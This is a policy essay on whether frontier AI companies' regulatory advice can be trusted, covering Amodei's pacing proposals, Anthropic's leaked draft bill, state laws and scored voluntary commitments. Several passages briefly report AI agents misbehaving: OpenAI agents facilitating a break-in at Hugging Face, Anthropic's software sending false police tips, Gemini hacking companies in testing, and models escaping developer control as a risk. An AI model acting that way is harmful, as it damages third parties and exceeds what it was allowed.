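In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI development. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) at every frontier company, common rules for AI companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. He thinks a company cannot reconcile such a concern with its own interests for long. In his view, all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise any that get in its way.

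Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from the company's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's work as auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. His argument does not depend on Amodei's motives. Making the evaluators' access a legal duty and paying them from another source can meet it.

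Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for a law that would let the government block a model. Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. They would have had little reason to support the plan if it helped only Anthropic, but it might help all the leading companies at the expense of everyone behind them.

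Smaller developers and their investors complain that safety rules entrench the companies already in the lead. Even a small company has to pay for lawyers, tests and paperwork, so the same rule burdens it more than a large one. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, describes how Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, applied this to useful rules. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can bear the cost far better than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, and many smaller banks left the business. A rule can therefore protect the public and also favour big companies.

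How much a rule entrenches incumbents depends on its details. The revenue threshold in SB 53 spares most start-ups. One expert told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Stigler found that politics can favour small firms, because they have more influence there than in the market. For example, the first oil import quotas gave the smallest refineries 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%.

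In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, went further and accused Anthropic in a post on X of using fear to capture regulation. He also blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. Karpf thinks the fear is real and wants stronger public enforcement, while Sacks treated the fear as a tactic and wanted fewer rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how alarm can lead to capture without bad faith. Lawmakers hurry to protect the public, know they lack expertise, and get it from dominant technology companies with a stake in the outcome.

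Outsiders can test Sacks's accusation, because independent testers should not find dangers that companies invented. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not profit from the companies' rules, found one of the claimed dangers when it tested GPT-6 Astra. A company could still exaggerate a real danger or propose a self-serving remedy, so each warning needs its own check.

The fourth group of critics says that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that attention to text and image generators leaves police, military and surveillance uses ignored. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, analysed 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what it classifies as capture mechanisms. One of the two most common categories was companies violating antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour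 laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The paper does not claim to measure how much capture occurs, and news coverage is a poor guide to that because reporters choose what to cover.

The journalist Brian Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant points out that none of the incidents in the summer of 2026 would have met this threshold. In one, OpenAI's software facilitated a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, and in another, Anthropic's software sent false tips to the Philadelphia police. He exaggerates when he says that the bill would legally permit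 smaller harms, because a limit on the power to block models does not make hacking lawful. But he is right that a law written around catastrophes gives officials no new power over the failures that have happened so far. Supporting the broader claim that fear of catastrophe prevents other laws from passing would require examples of a privacy or labour bill that failed for this reason.

### Three replies

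Defenders of the companies reply that a motive does not refute an argument. This is true when officials can check the company's claims. If a company publishes a test for whether a model helps people build biological weapons, other scientists can run it and find its flaws, regardless of who profits. The reply is much weaker when officials have to take the company's word, for example about the results of a test on an unreleased model, because the company's motive is then one of the few things they can use to judge the claim.

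How much officials can check depends on what companies give them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 possible federal rules and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory of capture in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, but it also means businesses gave officials less to verify. The study covers every kind of business and only written comments, so it cannot show what frontier developers tell officials in private.

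A second reply is that companies sometimes take positions that cost them money, which a purely selfish adviser would not do. Anthropic's contract dispute with the government over military use is one example. But other apparent sacrifices cost a company little. OpenAI put off its listing, which Karpf faults Amodei for not doing. Altman was reportedly holding out for a higher valuation, though, and a delay for that reason is not evidence of caution (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

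A company can also give up less than it seems to by supporting strict rules. If a law delays every company's models, no company loses customers to a rival because of the delay. In the worked example, such a law might remove most of the $2 billion that the company would gain by breaking its promise. A company would want this law if it was worried about safety or if it was merely tired of competing. Officials cannot tell from the request which motive a company has, but they may not need to know if independent experts think the law is good.

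The third reply is that opponents of regulation have interests too. Birhane and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman formed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz among the companies and executives whose accusations seem self-serving. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It predicts that an AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, because AI threatens their income.

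This is a good reason to distrust the opponents, but it does not make the developers more trustworthy. Officials learn most when people with opposed interests agree on a fact, such as when a company that wants a rule and an investor who opposes it both accept the same test result.

### Signs of costly advice

Officials can look for signs that a company's advice goes against its interests. The most useful sign is whether the proposed rule would make the company change what it does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require their existing practices, because they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Merchant makes this charge against Anthropic's bill, which he says would not change how the company does business. A company could answer such a charge by naming a model it would have had to delay under the rule,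 or a safeguard it would have to buy.

Another sign is whether the company asks for enforcement strong enough to restrain it. If it supports a duty but wants a fine of $1 million and no inspections, it has accepted a rule it could afford to break. It would take a real risk by asking for penalties proportional to its revenue, or for inspectors it could neither pay nor dismiss.

Officials should also notice when a company volunteers evidence that weakens its own case, as when Karnofsky admitted that Anthropic had no compelling evidence of a high biological risk. A company that only wanted to frighten legislators would have kept quiet about this. A company that never makes such admissions is probably leaving something out, though a single admission does not make the rest of its advice reliable.

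Finally, the company should take the same position in private as in public. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation publicly are much less supportive in private. Public praise for a bill is weak evidence of support if the company's lobbyists are asking for a higher threshold or a smaller fine, so an official should compare the company's speeches with its lobbying disclosures and the amendments it requested.

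## Which laws the companies ask for and which they fight

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each told the American government how they wanted it to govern frontier AI. Microsoft had published its own plan in 2023. An official can compare such proposals by asking who would test the models, who would pay the testers, and who could stop a release and what they would have to prove. The official should also ask which state laws a proposal would override, because a weak federal law can remove stronger state ones, and what the company would have to do that it does not do already.

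In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared these five companies, which they considered the most vocal major developers. The list leaves out xAI. Anthropic appears twice below because the bill it drafted in October differs from the framework it published in June.

| Proposal | Who tests, and who pays | Who could stop a release | Main change for the company |
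|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Independent evaluators, perhaps with public money or a common industry fund | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | An outsider publishes a review of its risk reports, and it could lose a release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves; the developer may pay them | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves an imminent catastrophe | It needs an evaluator, who must report imminent risks within 72 hours |
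| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, with public money, plus a yearly auditor that the developer hires | Only the developer | It waits for CAISI's test, up to a deadline, and publishes its response |
| Google, 2026 | The developer certifies its own model and audit firms check yearly; industry funds the supervising body | No official with a general power to block | It certifies major releases and accepts audits |
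| Meta, 2026 | The government, using partly trained models | Only the developer | It shares unfinished models and lends technical staff |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Outside testers, as part of licensing | A licensing body | It needs licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them |

### What happens after a bad test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and Anthropic's framework appeared eight days apart, and both would require outside testing of the most capable models. They differ most over what should follow a bad result. OpenAI wants CAISI to test models before release and recommend fixes, but "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and explain the decision publicly.

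OpenAI would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware. Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI properly and to start compulsory testing only when CAISI is ready. But a later Congress could make the requirement ineffective by cutting CAISI's already small budget.

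OpenAI once supported stricter regulation than it does now. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, surveyed what three leading developers had asked for by 2023 and recorded OpenAI as a supporter of licensing. Microsoft's plan dates from the same year. Licensing requires a developer to satisfy an official before releasing a model, while OpenAI's current plan lets officials say that a model is dangerous but gives them no power to stop its release.

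Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, or FARO, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise, much as brokers fund a regulator in American finance. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. At first, audit firms would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own stated process. Khan objects that OpenAI's audits would likewise test a company against the framework it wrote itself, so a company with weak rules could pass every year.

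Meta rejects pre-release review altogether. Mark Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. Meta's alternative is useful because it would give the government access to models while they are still in training, when officials know least about them. But the plan does not mention external audits, officials would still have no power to act on what they learned, and the public would learn nothing.

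### Who pays, and which state laws survive

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warns that companies may shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, with money from the government or a common industry fund. These are the strongest safeguards for evaluators in any of the proposals, but they are only suggestions, and the October bill left them out. The bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator on those terms would still be paid after reporting a bad result, but may worry about not being hired again the next year.

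OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that federal law could override state law on frontier AI (preemption), but on different conditions. Anthropic's June framework says that Congress should override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and that courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. OpenAI would have the federal law build on those of California, New York and Illinois and then override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can abolish a state law in a day, while CAISI's tests and a supply of qualified auditors would take years to build. If a single act overrode state law and set up the federal system, California's penalties could disappear before anything replaced them.

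### What an official could prove in time

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential text of the Anthropic draft bill that Merchant criticised. Under the bill, a model could be blocked only if it risked causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

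Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a model that is very good at hacking. (The figures in this example are invented.) In tests, the model broke into six of ten simulated company networks. The developer's safeguards stop most harmful requests, but not all. An outside evaluator estimates a 10% chance that criminals will use the model to cause a $5 billion disaster within a year, but says the true figure could be 2% or 30%.

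A Commerce official could easily show that the danger is foreseeable, but showing its size is harder because a break-in on a simulated network does no real damage. The official would need to estimate how many criminals would get past the safeguards, which real systems they would reach and how long the damage would last. Real incidents would help only a little. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, which took a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during testing. These cases show that models can break into real systems, but none came near the threshold.

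Imminence would probably be the hardest part. Before release, no known criminal has the model or a plan to use it. A one-in-ten chance of disaster over the next year is alarming, but the developer's lawyers would say it is not imminent. The judge might disagree, since the release itself is only two weeks away, but the official would have to act without being sure of that.

The court would not have to defer to Commerce or to the evaluator. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. If the delay would cost the developer $2 billion, its accountants could document that loss precisely. The official could offer only an expected loss of $500 million, from a 10% chance of losing $5 billion, based on an estimate that the evaluator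 admits is shaky. A judge who simply compared the two figures would allow the release, even though the developer would keep the gain while strangers bore the loss.

The evidence would improve with time:

| When | What the official could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before release | Test results and the evaluator's 10% estimate | No known attacker and no firm damage figure |
| A month after release | Several break-ins costing $40 million in total | Losses at 4% of the threshold |
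| After a major attack | Damage of $1.5 billion | The harm has happened |

The official's best chance would be to learn of a specific plot, for example if an intelligence agency caught a group preparing to attack hospitals with the model. The bill would suit that emergency, but it would do little about a model that is dangerous because thousands of unknown people could misuse it.

The same official would have much less to prove under one version of Anthropic's June framework. The agency could act if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The official could show the court the evaluator's report instead of predicting an attack. The framework also suggests temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

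However, the June framework was less strict than Anthropic's critics sometimes imply. It recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, the source of the October bill's numbers, and listed a court requirement as one option. Another option would have barred the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk, so a lenient evaluator could have prevented it from acting. The October bill at least lets Commerce make its own case, but it kept the court requirement, added a requirement that the risk be imminent, and dropped the easier grounds for action.

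### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker, because it sets no standards for evaluators and makes it harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim thinks its provisions on company security, escaping models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

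Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. He also argued that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws such as SB 53, but only Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

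Anthropic at first stood by the draft bill. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, published a longer reply, quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that a few congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause to leave states a larger role, including over standards for evaluators. He also said that the damage threshold came straight from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

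Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that the government never used it. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that a court can restrain a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer, and that a frontier model could do irreversible damage. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

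Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. The Miami Herald reported that the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both for all customers the next day. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) described an administration "fumbling toward using ever more drastic levers of state power". Cimino said that Anthropic's draft bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so it would not have prevented an order like the one in June. But it would have made it difficult to use a safety law, which is the more orderly route.

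A temporary block with a quick hearing would address the fear of government abuse better than a heavy burden of proof, which protects reckless developers as well as persecuted ones. The government would have to justify the block to a judge within days, and a block imposed as a political vendetta would be hard to defend.

Anthropic's position changed again on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also slow both the use of AI to improve AI and the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. That is at least four times the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself.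 The proposal meets the test of advising against one's own interest better than anything in the October bill, although it would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

Parekh describes the new plan as a federal floor, which would leave states free to pass stricter laws. The plan came six weeks after the leak and shortly after elections that gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Anthropic may have changed its mind because of criticism, or it may have adjusted its request to suit the new Congress.

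### Laws in Europe and the states

The companies' lobbying on actual bills is better evidence of which laws they want than their blueprints are, because a company that opposes a bill with a real chance of passing has something to lose. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act. At the time, its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI later signed the Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

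California's SB 1047 was the hardest test, because it would have let the state act before a disaster. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" in a 2024 letter, which the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* discusses. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding how they must prevent them. Legislators accepted part of this, and Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, even though it would have covered xAI.

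Anthropic helped to weaken the kind of rule it now asks Congress for. In 2024 it said that the catastrophes were still hypothetical and best practice was still developing, which was a respectable reason at the time. But if the original bill had become law, California would have had two more years of experience with preventive enforcement.

SB 53 required much less of developers. In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to support it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. As Anthropic said in its endorsement, it already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, so the law required little new work from it. But the endorsement drew the attack from David Sacks, a political risk that no other major developer openly shared. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure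 the bill's supporters. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint now calls SB 53 part of the foundation for federal law.

Anthropic's position on New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. After the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that some key definitions were too broad or unclear for developers to know how to comply. Anthropic now lists RAISE among the laws it has advocated for. The two positions are compatible, because Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes to the bill before signing it that December. But the list does not mention that Anthropic criticised the version the legislature passed.

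Later state laws require more. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which the California State Senate calls the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both now praise it, but they disagree about a Massachusetts bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the bill, while OpenAI has written to legislators to object and to suggest a requirement like the one in Illinois. Anthropic's support matters more here than it did for SB 53, because its main rival thinks the bill goes too far and legislators could still change it.

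### The fight over federal preemption

In June 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as "far too blunt an instrument", Quartz reported, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. A year later Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). The draft bill Anthropic circulated that autumn was not that rigorous. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but it left out the licensing and the easier grounds for blocking a model that Anthropic had suggested in June.

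Anthropic also has enough influence to delay a bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), relaying a Punchbowl report, said that disagreements with the company had put a bipartisan Senate agreement on hold. Sources told Gold in September that the senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Unless Anthropic's objections become public, outsiders cannot tell whether it was holding out for a stronger law or resisting one.

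### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence which legislators are elected. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (12 February 2026) reported a donation to Public First, a group that supports congressional candidates who want AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. Meta set up its own committee in September 2025 and promised tens of millions of dollars for state races.

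Leading the Future's main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but his donations are personal and do not commit the company. Officials who read OpenAI's praise for RAISE should still know that he was helping to fund a campaign against Bores.

Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First is weak evidence of sacrifice, since by late 2026 the company owed more than nine times that amount every day for computing power. The donation also serves Anthropic's interests if the candidates it helps later favour the company's version of the rules. Still, Public First gave legislators who support regulation some protection against a much richer opponent.

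The richer side does not always win. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in May 2026 that Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 unanimously, despite opposition from trade associations and a group tied to Andreessen Horowitz.

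## Whether companies kept their voluntary promises

Whether AI companies kept their past promises to governments shows how they behave when no law binds them. They have made two large sets of such promises. In 2023, 15 companies accepted eight commitments on safety, security and public trust from the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and act on them. Companies that broke these promises risked embarrassment but not fines. The White House set up no system for checking compliance, so outside researchers checked it.

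### How to score a promise

Researchers split a promise into indicators, which are narrow questions they can answer with evidence. They then gather public evidence, score each indicator and average the scores, and every step leaves room for judgement.

Suppose an invented company promises that its own staff and outside experts will test every model, that it will publish the results, and that it will guard its models against theft. A researcher might use four indicators:

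| Indicator | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff test every model | A published report describes the tests |
| Outside experts test every model | A university team had the model for two days |
| The company publishes the results | The results are on its website |
| The company guards its models against theft | None |

The promise sets no minimum for outside testing, so a strict researcher would give no point for the two days and a lenient one would give a full point. The researcher also has to choose how to weight the indicators. Three of the four concern testing, so a plain average gives testing three quarters of the weight. Counting testing and security equally would be just as reasonable, as would counting security double because nobody can take back a stolen model.

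| Weighting | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Each indicator counts equally | 50% | 75% |
| Testing and security count equally | 33% | 50% |
| Security counts double | 22% | 33% |

The same evidence therefore gives scores from 22% to 75%. Clearer wording, such as at least 30 days for the outside experts, would remove the difference between the columns but not the difference between the rows, because people disagree about which promises matter most.

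### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators taken from the text of the commitments, each worth one point or none. A point required evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest.

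Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. The researchers gave Meta the point for this promise because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

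Different versions of the paper give the companies' average score as 52%, 53% or 54%. The results section of the final version, published in October 2025, gives 53.3%, which matches the full table of scores, where the companies earned 256 of 480 possible points. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
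|---|---|
| To mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| To report models' abilities, limits and risks publicly | 64% |
| To study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| To share information about dangers with governments and each other | 53% |
| To have insiders and outsiders probe models for dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| To apply AI to problems such as disease, and to educate the public | 35% |
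| To reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| To protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for protecting model weights, 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has a zero in the abstract but full marks in the table of scores. The full marks raise the average to 22.9% and leave ten companies at zero, but protecting weights still ranks last.

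The high score for marking AI-made content is partly inflated, because half of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images and got the points for having nothing to mark. The companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) repeats that companies kept this kind of promise best.

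For a government that relies on these companies for information, the most important indicator is whether they shared non-public information with it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this indicator, through their 2024 agreements with CAISI. Google and Microsoft had no such agreements until May 2026, almost three years after their promise. They could argue that they never broke it, because they had promised only to "work toward" sharing information.

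The companies sometimes overstated their compliance. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its payments to people who find security flaws, but did not say that these covered flaws in its AI systems.

### Whether the promises changed behaviour

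The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The gap was larger between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, and the other companies. The forum's six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) averaged 74.4%, and the others averaged 40.7%.

All six members signed in July 2023. The only other company to sign then, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. Early signers therefore scored high only if they were also large developers of frontier models.

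Large developers had the advantage of safety teams and long published reports on their models, which gave the researchers more to credit. The Forum also publishes technical guidance on carrying out safety commitments. Some later signatories developed few or no models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. Membership earned most members a point, because one indicator was whether a company belonged to a group that shares information about risks. That point was worth only 3.3% of the total score, so it explains little of the 34-point gap.

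None of this proves that the promises made companies behave better. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better. A company that already tests its models for danger gives up nothing by promising to do so, and is likely to sign early. The researchers also searched for actions since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did before signing. A better test would score the same companies before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that never did. Without that comparison, OpenAI's score of 83% shows that its conduct largely matched the promises, but doesn't show whether the White House changed that conduct.

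The promises may still have been useful. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said the promises were a good first step, because they came faster than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in use. This is a reason to try out a rule as a promise, but the trial only helps if somebody checks what happened.

### Who published a safety framework

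The Seoul commitments were more specific. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep the risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish a framework by February 2025, which was the easiest promise to check.

Only four companies had published a safety framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Twelve of the eventual 20 signatories had done so by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having broken their promise, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi had not published a framework either. IBM and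 Samsung also signed but are not among the twelve.

All six companies that this reference compares published a framework, though xAI had only a draft until August 2025, six months after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework in July 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit. By then Anthropic and Meta had each said in a survey that it had put most of its framework into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still doing so.

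### How the frameworks scored

Publishing a framework keeps only part of the promise, because a vague document may commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the text of all twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them and reduces them, and who is responsible. A framework scores zero on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm wording scores higher than phrases such as "may consider".

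Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since older industries had decades to develop their practices. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best clause on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. Most companies could therefore improve their scores greatly by using clauses that already exist.

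The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six subjects, including risk assessment, governance and the harm AI is already doing. The evidence consisted of 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give them. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F zero, and no company scored above C+.

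| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | SaferAI on its framework, 2025 | Institute on its framework, 2026 | Institute overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

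OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% in two of these columns measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether there was any adequate public evidence that a company had done what it promised, while SaferAI compared each company's framework with the practices of a nuclear plant. The order of the companies therefore means more than the scores. All three groups of graders put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, and both groups that graded xAI put it last, one among six of these companies and the other among five.

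This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators for frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The companies' rankings also depend on what is being assessed. SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described threats in more detail and relied less on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

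### What public evidence cannot show

All of these scores depend on what companies disclose. A company that protects its models well but keeps quiet about it gets no credit, even though secrecy about security is often sensible. Some of the 10 or 11 companies that scored zero for protecting weights may therefore have good security. A company could also publish an excellent policy and secretly ignore it without lowering its score. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

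Some breaches do become public. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company also dropped specific danger thresholds that were in the framework's draft, and Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded them. SaferAI graded only the text of the frameworks, so the missing model card did not lower xAI's score of 16%.

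SB 53 can discourage disclosure, because California can enforce the same specific commitments that raise a company's score. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise vaguer wording. A low score may reflect legal caution as well as poor safety practice, though vague wording that protects a company also makes it harder to hold to account.

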